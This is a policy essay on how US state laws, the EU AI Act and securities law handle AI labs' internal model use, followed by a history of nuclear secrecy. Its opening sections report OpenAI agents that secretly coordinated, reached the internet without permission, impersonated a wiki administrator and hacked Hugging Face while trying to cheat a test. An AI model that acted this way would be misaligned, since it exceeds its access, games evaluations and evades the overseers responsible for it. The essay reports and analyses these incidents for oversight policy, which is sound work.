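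A team inside OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board. When the agents' heavy use caused an outage in early July, staff closed some of the security holes, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

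Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without attributing it to OpenAI. OpenAI says that one of its own alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, and that it connected them to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part. A week later it added that the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

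In August, OpenAI gave a fuller account at Black Hat, a security conference, of weeks of undetected activity inside its own systems. The activity began on 7 May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026). OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. The public learned on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. When OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

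The takeover of the German-language wiki by OpenAI agents took even longer to become public. The agents had used the old site to collaborate on tasks, and on 26 May they began posing as one of its administrators. Moody wrote on 9 September that the takeover had been public for only a few days and that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. "Many months" may be a slight exaggeration, since the impersonation, the only event with a date, had begun about three and a half months earlier.

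| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for others on an internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | August |
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw agents using the message board and the internet | One internal team | August |
| 26 May | Agents began posing as an administrator of the German-language wiki | Unclear; OpenAI reportedly knew months before disclosure | Early September |
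| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Security staff, whose leaders did not know of the message board | August |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped them | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI found the activity and linked it to Hugging Face | OpenAI | 21 July |
| After the incident | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI | 18 August |

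OpenAI went public quickly once it had made the connection to Hugging Face. By then, another company had been harmed and had announced it. The activity inside OpenAI's own systems at first had no outside victim to report it, and it stayed out of public view for about twelve weeks.

A rule tied to release would never have applied to the main model. A rule tied to internal deployment might have missed it too, because the agents were in training and testing and, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by CyberScoop, only a small number of staff used the model for research. A duty to report unauthorised internet access could have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside expert might then have asked OpenAI to check what else the agents were doing.

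But a company can report only what its staff recognise and pass on. Some American laws already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but if a deadline starts when the company "knows" about an incident, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It also expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes may make future reports more accurate, but nobody outside the company can yet check how well they work.

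### California's lawsuit

After OpenAI disclosed its role, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued the company on 16 November. His case relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

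Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

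The difference between 80 and 27 does not by itself show that OpenAI hid anything serious. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and in late July the company said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the incidents were without a description of each one, and Bonta says OpenAI withheld those descriptions.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint of unfairness has some merit, since the UK AI Security Institute had an incident with agents in its own tests, but it does not address the allegation about the missing details.

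The two sides give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI claimed to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has publicly credited its own security alert. A dated report to a regulator at the time would have helped to resolve this. Without one, a court may have to reconstruct the events from company records.

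Other states have also asked for more information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that Pennsylvania was joining a coalition of 15 states. The announcement describes the model as one that OpenAI "released" in July, although OpenAI had kept the main model in the attack inside the company.

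## What must labs already report?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may require something similar, but it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company does not release. All these rules concern severe risks, and none requires a lab to state how much faster its research is going.

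### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties most relevant here apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

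Both thresholds can leave internal use unreported. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could use its models only for research and owe the state no report on internal use because it has no revenue. The computing threshold applies to each model separately, so a lab that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations than the threshold can use that model internally without reporting on it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes.

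The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Giving a model to the developer's own staff does not count as deployment, so the report is due only on release.

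The law addresses internal use through the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must publish online to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.12(a)(10), the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally" and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.

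A framework describes a method and need not mention any particular model. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. A lab with a strict, specific framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. A lab can loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

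Section 22757.12(d) requires the report that comes closest to early disclosure. A large developer must summarise "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The company picks the schedule and only has to tell the Office in writing.

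Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary without the underlying test results or logs, and the law does not list what the summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both SB 53 and the EU's code for AI developers for this. SB 53 also requires a summary of "any" assessment, which leaves it unclear whether a company that made no new assessment in a given quarter must report anything.

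Catastrophic risk has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
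- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include faster research. A company could reasonably decide that doubling its research speed makes a loss of control more likely and explain this in its summary, or it could decide that its safeguards have kept up and leave the doubling out of the summary.

### Incidents, secrecy and enforcement in California

A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

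Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts once it has come about and caused harm. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

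Much of what happened inside OpenAI in May 2026 would probably not qualify, because SB 53 contains no simple duty to report that an agent gained access it was not supposed to have. The agents that left each other messages and reached the internet did not injure anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report them only if it judged that they had deceived the company and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue about either condition long after the 15-day reporting deadline.

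The public cannot see the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The Office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and reports from employees to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this as a power to pass on "reports", but the law does not list internal-use summaries among them. An official who read in a summary that a lab's research had doubled in speed would have no express power to tell the governor.

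From 2027 the Office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. It has no such duty for the quarterly summaries of internal use, so the legislature has no clear way to learn from them.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. But the term covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a research engineer who noticed that agents were doing most of the team's work would probably not be covered.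 California separately protects people who report violations of the law, but that would not help an engineer who reported only that research had doubled in speed, because that is not illegal.

Only large developers can be penalized for breaking the reporting rules. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

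### What New York and Illinois change

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has largely the same text. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

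Reports go to a new office, funded by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. This fixes an odd feature of California's law, though the public still can't see the summaries.

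Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. This is better than California's "discovering" standard because a company cannot delay the deadline by not reaching a conclusion. The rule still does not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's, which would have mattered at OpenAI.

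Large developers must also register with the office and renew every two years. The form covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

The most useful difference may be that the New York State Senate authorised the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office has not yet used this power, but it could perhaps do so to ask for figures on research automation without waiting for a new law. A company might object that such figures have too little to do with catastrophic risk, and the wording does not clearly rule out that objection.

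Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines whistleblower protection like California's with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and higher penalties for repeat violations. The state's emergency management agency receives the internal-use summaries, and any schedule other than quarterly needs its agreement. As in California, the provision for passing on reports does not mention these summaries.

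The main addition is an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's most significant departure from the other two. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and whatever else the work reasonably requires. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

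The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law sets no such delay for the internal-use summary, so that duty appears to begin with the rest of the law in January 2027. For a year, Illinois can therefore receive summaries of risk assessments from companies that it does not yet require to explain how they make those assessments. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to publish a framework.

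Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. That seems right for the large American labs, though the laws set a low standard for internal use.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model, roughly the trained weights, from a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, it refers only to placing them on the market. The strictest duties for these models, to assess and reduce "systemic risk", therefore seem to begin when a developer sells or releases one.

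*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the case that the Act can apply earlier. Its argument about AI systems relies on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American lab that gives its European staff an internal coding agent would fit that description. The Act can also cover a provider outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, for example when a lab runs an agent in California and shares the resulting research with colleagues in Dublin.

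Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A model needs tools, computing power and access to code before it can do useful research, and adding these turns it into a system. On this argument, a lab legally places a model on the market when it lets the model work as an internal agent.

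Pistillo also considers a simpler reading, in which "placing on the market" would cover any supply of a model for business use, including use by the company that made it. The European Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include one used for "internal processes". But it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of the phrase well, and it leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

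That recital also contains the best argument for the other side. It adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that its research is such a process. The obvious reply is that a company that sells models cannot provide its next product without the research behind it. This reply is fairly strong when the research leads directly to a model for sale, but weaker for exploratory work or for a model the company never intends to sell. Both sides rely on a recital, which can help a court interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them.

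### The research exemption

The Act excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If this covered all AI research, a lab could automate its whole research programme without the Act applying. Pistillo reads the exemption much more narrowly. The word "sole" rules out a model that also writes marketing copy or goes on sale later, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

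The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw behaves would be scientific. Using a model to help the company use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, and the exemption would not cover it.

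The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Pistillo acknowledges that some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new training method may begin as basic research and end up in the company's next product. Even so, a general-purpose model that a lab uses to build commercial models fits poorly within an exemption limited to a "sole" scientific purpose. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

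The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo takes this to mean the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. This reading suits a finished model better than a snapshot that researchers use while training continues, because the snapshot is in service and under development at the same time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a lab could argue that a model working on research inside the company is not yet a general-purpose model.

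Pistillo reads the Act as generally covering internal deployment, with narrow exemptions. That reading fits both the text and the purpose of the rules on systemic risk. But Pistillo also calls the question open, and a company today would have a reasonable argument for not sending EU regulators a report on an internal model.

### The EU notice and the Code of Practice

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must give notice within two weeks after the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan in advance how much computation a large training run will use, so a provider will often know before training ends that its model will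 meet the test.

This notice could therefore reach a government earlier than any of the state reports. In it, the lab tells the Commission that a powerful model exists or is on the way, and provides the information, usually about computing power, needed to show that the model meets the test. The lab does not have to describe how its staff use the model. If it does not plan to sell the model in Europe, whether it must file the notice depends on the same dispute about internal use.

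The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses research much more directly. Signatories must assess several possible sources of systemic risk, and Appendix 1.3.1 names a model's capacity for automating AI research as one of them. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that decline, as Meta did in 2025, are not bound by the Code but must still comply with the Act by other means.

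Under Measure 7.1, a signatory's Model Report to the EU's AI Office must describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. No current American rule calls as explicitly for information about a lab's use of AI in research. But a company could truthfully meet both requirements in a few sentences without estimating how much AI speeds up its research.

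The Model Report is due when the company places the model on the market, so for a purely internal model, according to Kwon and Casper, the AI Office mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. Delaney and colleagues put the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on severity.

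### Gaps that remain when companies comply

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a proposed federal law. They found that unclear scope, fixed reporting dates and a lack of independent information could all let internal systems escape oversight.

They criticise California and New York for never defining "extensive" internal use. The criticism is fair but affects less of the law than they suggest. The word appears in the requirements for the published framework, where it helps determine when a company must review its safeguards. The quarterly summary covers risk from any internal use, so a lab cannot avoid reporting that risk by arguing that only a few researchers have the model.

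Their point about timing is stronger. A company could assess a system in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the system might be far more capable, even though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria. According to Pistillo, METR estimated that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March 2026. With that lead and a report every three months, a model could go from first internal use to public release between two reports. The EU's Code ties updates to changes in the model instead of the calendar, but the company still decides which changes are material.

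Third, regulators have almost no other source of information. Customers, rivals and journalists can test a company's claims about a model it sells, but only the company's staff can observe an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need to know how capable a system is to establish that it can demand information about that system. Through registration, officials in New York and Illinois at least know which companies to ask.

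The Illinois audit will partly close this gap, because an outsider will be able to compare a company's documents with its conduct. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework. If neither requires the company to measure its research speed, an auditor could approve everything without learning that the speed had doubled.

### Federal law and investors

AI companies briefly had a federal duty to report on models before releasing them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training or planning to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report on their training activities, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finalised it when President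 Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress has not restored the duty.

Under the order, officials would have learned about a large model months before its release, but companies would not have had to report what the model did for their own research. A Biden memorandum of October 2024 came closer to covering this. It directed the Commerce Department to focus on testing several capabilities, including whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous abilities. Such tests would have produced evidence about what models can do, not about how a lab uses them.

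A company listed on a stock exchange also has duties to its investors. American securities law requires it to describe its business and main risks in its prospectus and annual reports, and to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The law has no specific rule on research automation. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A doubling of research speed could well meet that standard at a company whose value depends on its next model, but the company first decides for itself whether it does, and may describe the change in general terms.

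A listed company also does not have to reveal every important fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A lab would risk a lawsuit if it told investors that AI had barely changed its research speed when its own estimates showed that the speed had doubled. Saying nothing about research speed would be much safer. Securities law therefore does more to keep companies' voluntary statements accurate than to make them report.

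### A model finished in January and released in July

Suppose a lab finishes a model on 15 January 2027 and gives it to its researchers the same day. The model doubles the speed of their work. Nothing goes wrong, and the lab releases nothing until it starts selling the model on 15 July. The lab is a large frontier developer with staff in all three states and in the EU, and the model is above every computing threshold. The lab reports at the end of each quarter, has signed the EU's Code, and has shares that trade in New York.

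| Rule | Due before release | To whom and when | Due at release | Must the lab mention the speed-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially, by 31 March and 30 June | Public transparency report | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same kind of summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services, confidentially, on the same dates | Public transparency report | No, unless the office adds a requirement |
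| Illinois, SB 315 | The same kind of summary | Emergency management agency, confidentially, on the same dates | Public transparency report; no audit until 2028 | No |
| EU, if the Act does not reach internal use | Notice that the model meets the test for systemic risk | European Commission, within two weeks of the lab knowing, probably before January | Model Report to the AI Office | It must describe the model's use in research, but not the speed |
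| EU, if Pistillo is right | The same notice, and the Model Report | Commission as above; AI Office by 15 January | Updated Model Report if the model or its risks have changed materially | As above |
| 2023 executive order | Nothing, since its revocation | None | Nothing | No |
| Securities law | Ordinary quarterly report | Investors and the public, by mid-May | Next quarterly report, in August | Only if it is material to something the report must cover |

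The lab must also have a framework on its website that covers internal use, and must have registered in New York and Illinois. It could have done both before the model existed, and the law doesn't require it to name the model in the framework or the registrations.

The first state summaries arrive 75 days after the researchers got the model. By then the lab, working at twice its old speed, has done research that would once have taken about 150 days. By the release in July, it has done a year's worth in six months. Each state agency may have received two summaries without learning of the speedup, and the public may have learned nothing.

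The speed-up is most likely to appear in a state summary through the lab's own framework. Pistillo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all included thresholds for automated AI research in their 2025 safety policies. One of Google's concerned AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If the lab's published framework has a similar threshold, the lab must assess the model as promised; otherwise, it has no comparable obligation. An honest summary of that assessment would probably mention the doubling.

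If the EU's AI Act covers internal use, which is disputed, the AI Office should receive a description in January of the model's role in research. Otherwise the lab can wait until July to send it, when the model has already helped to build its successor. Even in July, the public transparency reports in the three states contain less about that role. They must give the model's release date and intended uses, but not when staff began using it or what they used it for.

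If the lab cancels the release in July and keeps the model for its researchers, no state requires a transparency report. The lab can also argue that the EU doesn't require a Model Report. It would still have to file the confidential state summaries, but only because it has more than $500 million in revenue from other products.

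## How did nuclear secrecy work, and what did it do to oversight?

The new state AI laws rely on confidential summaries sent to small government offices. The United States tried a similar arrangement on a much larger scale with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. From 1946 to the 1970s, a limited number of officials, scientists and legislators with security clearances knew what the nuclear programme was doing, and everyone else depended on them to object if something was wrong. The many files that investigators have since opened show that some insiders did object, often for good reasons, but they usually lost when disclosure would have embarrassed the programme.

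### Wartime compartments and the Smyth Report

Nuclear secrecy began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its director, General Leslie Groves, split the work into compartments so that people learned little beyond what their own jobs required. Most elected officials knew nothing about the project. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him not to pursue the matter, and Truman agreed. He got a full explanation only in April 1945, after becoming president.

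Secrecy took priority over some safety measures during the Manhattan Project. Du Pont, the contractor at the Hanford plutonium plant, wanted to practise an evacuation in case of an accident. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because a drill would have ruined its security. The episode appears in the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential panel that spent more than a year searching government records.

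On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Officials thought releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office. The Smyth Report made a good deal of the science public, but Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

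Many of the project's scientists wanted more openness. In November 1945 Groves asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long. But in 1946 the reviewers who applied its policy released only about 500 of the project's hundreds of thousands of documents.

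### Information that is secret from birth

Congress set the peacetime rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill tried to distinguish basic science, which anyone could publish, from technical methods, which the government could restrict. Then news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April 1946 McMahon's committee had dropped the distinction and renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Richard Hewlett, the Atomic Energy Commission's historian, describes these changes in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

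The final law created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all information about how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and how to generate power from it. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming the country's defence and security.

Most American government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear information, is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it. People later called this information "born secret" or "born classified". Hewlett found that the Commission adopted this idea as a working assumption without ever using the term. Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) calls the arrangement a "new regime of secrecy". D'Agostino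 (2021) explains that nuclear information got its own category because the bomb seemed to threaten humanity in a way that no other secret did.

The Act did not say whether private citizens could create Restricted Data. In 1947 the attorney general told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private research, but he admitted that this reading was "not lacking in difficulties" and said an amendment could remove the doubt. The Commission forwarded the letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but nothing further happened, and nobody tested the question in court until 1979.

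To see Restricted Data, a person needed a clearance and a work-related reason. The Commission granted clearances after an investigation into the applicant's character, associations and loyalty. It could also revoke them, which gave it considerable power over scientists who disagreed with its policies.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee

The Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilian commissioners, took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. It ran the weapons programme and controlled the country's fissionable material. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, allowed private companies to build reactors. The Commission then had to both help the new industry grow and license its plants for safety. The first part of its annual report for 1965 is titled "Developmental and Promotional Activities". Having to promote the industry gave the Commission an obvious reason to dislike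 bad news about reactor safety.

Congress relied on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The Committee had nine senators, nine representatives and a cleared staff, and it handled nuclear legislation for both chambers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Commission to keep the Committee "fully and currently informed" of the Commission's activities. This was a strong duty, since most congressional committees had to know enough to ask an agency for information before they could get it.

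Secrecy left the rest of Congress dependent on the 18 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In its July 1947 report, the Atomic Energy Commission told both chambers that it could not present some important parts of its work in public, and that it discussed them with the Joint Committee instead. Senators outside the committee mostly had to trust its members' judgment of the Commission's work, because those members could not explain their reasons.

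### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years before many American officials expected. At a top-secret meeting afterwards, members of Congress debated whether they could trust the physicists who agreed that the test had taken place, according to a review of Wellerstein's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The government now had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

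A small group of people with security clearances debated the question that autumn, including the five commissioners, their scientific advisers, the Joint Committee, some weapons scientists and a few senior officials in the State and Defense Departments. The Commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met at the end of October. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six thought that nobody should ever make the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. The commissioners then split three to two against the programme, and McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, urged Truman to go ahead.

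Those in the circle therefore heard serious objections, but the objectors could not legally take their case to the public. Outsiders learned of the question by accident when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation, and he announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

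Twelve prominent physicists publicly called for a promise not to use the bomb first, but not until four days after the decision. That spring the Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The United States tested its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

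An open debate might well have ended the same way, because the Soviet test had frightened the country and McMahon's committee favoured the bomb. Secrecy did more damage to the quality of the debate than to its outcome. At the defence secretary's request, James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired another group that spent much of 1949 considering what the public should know about atomic weapons. The group deadlocked in October. ACHRE found that the majority, who opposed releasing more information, cited a lack of "public demand", but people could hardly demand details of a weapon they did not know their government was considering.

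The Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. After a former staff director of the Joint Committee wrote to the FBI, Oppenheimer faced charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations, but other cleared scientists could still see what might happen to someone who gave unpopular advice. The Energy Department withdrew the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

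### Plutonium injections and the fear of lawsuits

Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. They wanted to use the data to protect workers who handled plutonium, and did not expect the injections to help the patients. The Atomic Energy Commission had no documents showing that the first 17 patients had understood and agreed to the injections.

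In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Army's programme, recommended releasing a report on two of these patients. He thought it contained nothing the secrecy rules protected. A declassification officer at the new Commission disagreed in February 1947. According to ACHRE, the officer wrote that the report's coldly scientific manner would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could lead to "a devastating lawsuit".

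On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general instruction, telling the Commission's declassification staff not to release any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He told them to mark such papers secret, according to the text of his letter in Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994). The staff at first applied the instruction so strictly that they withheld even documents about routine health checks on plant workers.

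Until at least April 1949, the Commission also had its insurance and public relations officials review medical papers before release. In February 1948, according to ACHRE's archival notes, the insurance branch said that a paper on radiation "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. Workers who had been exposed to radiation had the most reason to read that paper. Meanwhile, the Commission said publicly that it limited secrecy to matters of national security.

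In July 1947 an official at Argonne National Laboratory asked the Commission to reconsider withholding the reports, and said the directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions saw no danger to the national interest in releasing them. The Commission refused because the researchers had not given the plutonium as treatment.

The Commission's new ethics rules ended up strengthening the secrecy. In two letters in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments on patients offer some hope of benefit and that doctors document the patient's consent. But the Commission did not circulate these rules widely, and it also used them to decide which old experiments it could reveal. The plutonium injections broke both rules, so the reports on them stayed secret. ACHRE found that the main scientific report, prepared in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971, although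 its data had shaped plutonium safety practices throughout that time.

A House subcommittee described the injections in 1986, but they drew little attention until *The Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients in November 1993. President Clinton set up ACHRE two months later. Nearly all the patients had died by 1996, when the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 subjects of the radiation experiments, almost half a century after an official had warned of a lawsuit.

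The government was less secretive about later radiation research on people. ACHRE found that it rarely classified the existence of such research after about 1950. Scientists published much of it in medical journals, though officials still hid some important details by other means. The plutonium case is therefore strong evidence of how a new agency handled embarrassing material it had inherited, but weaker evidence of how it treated research in general.

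### The iodine release at Hanford

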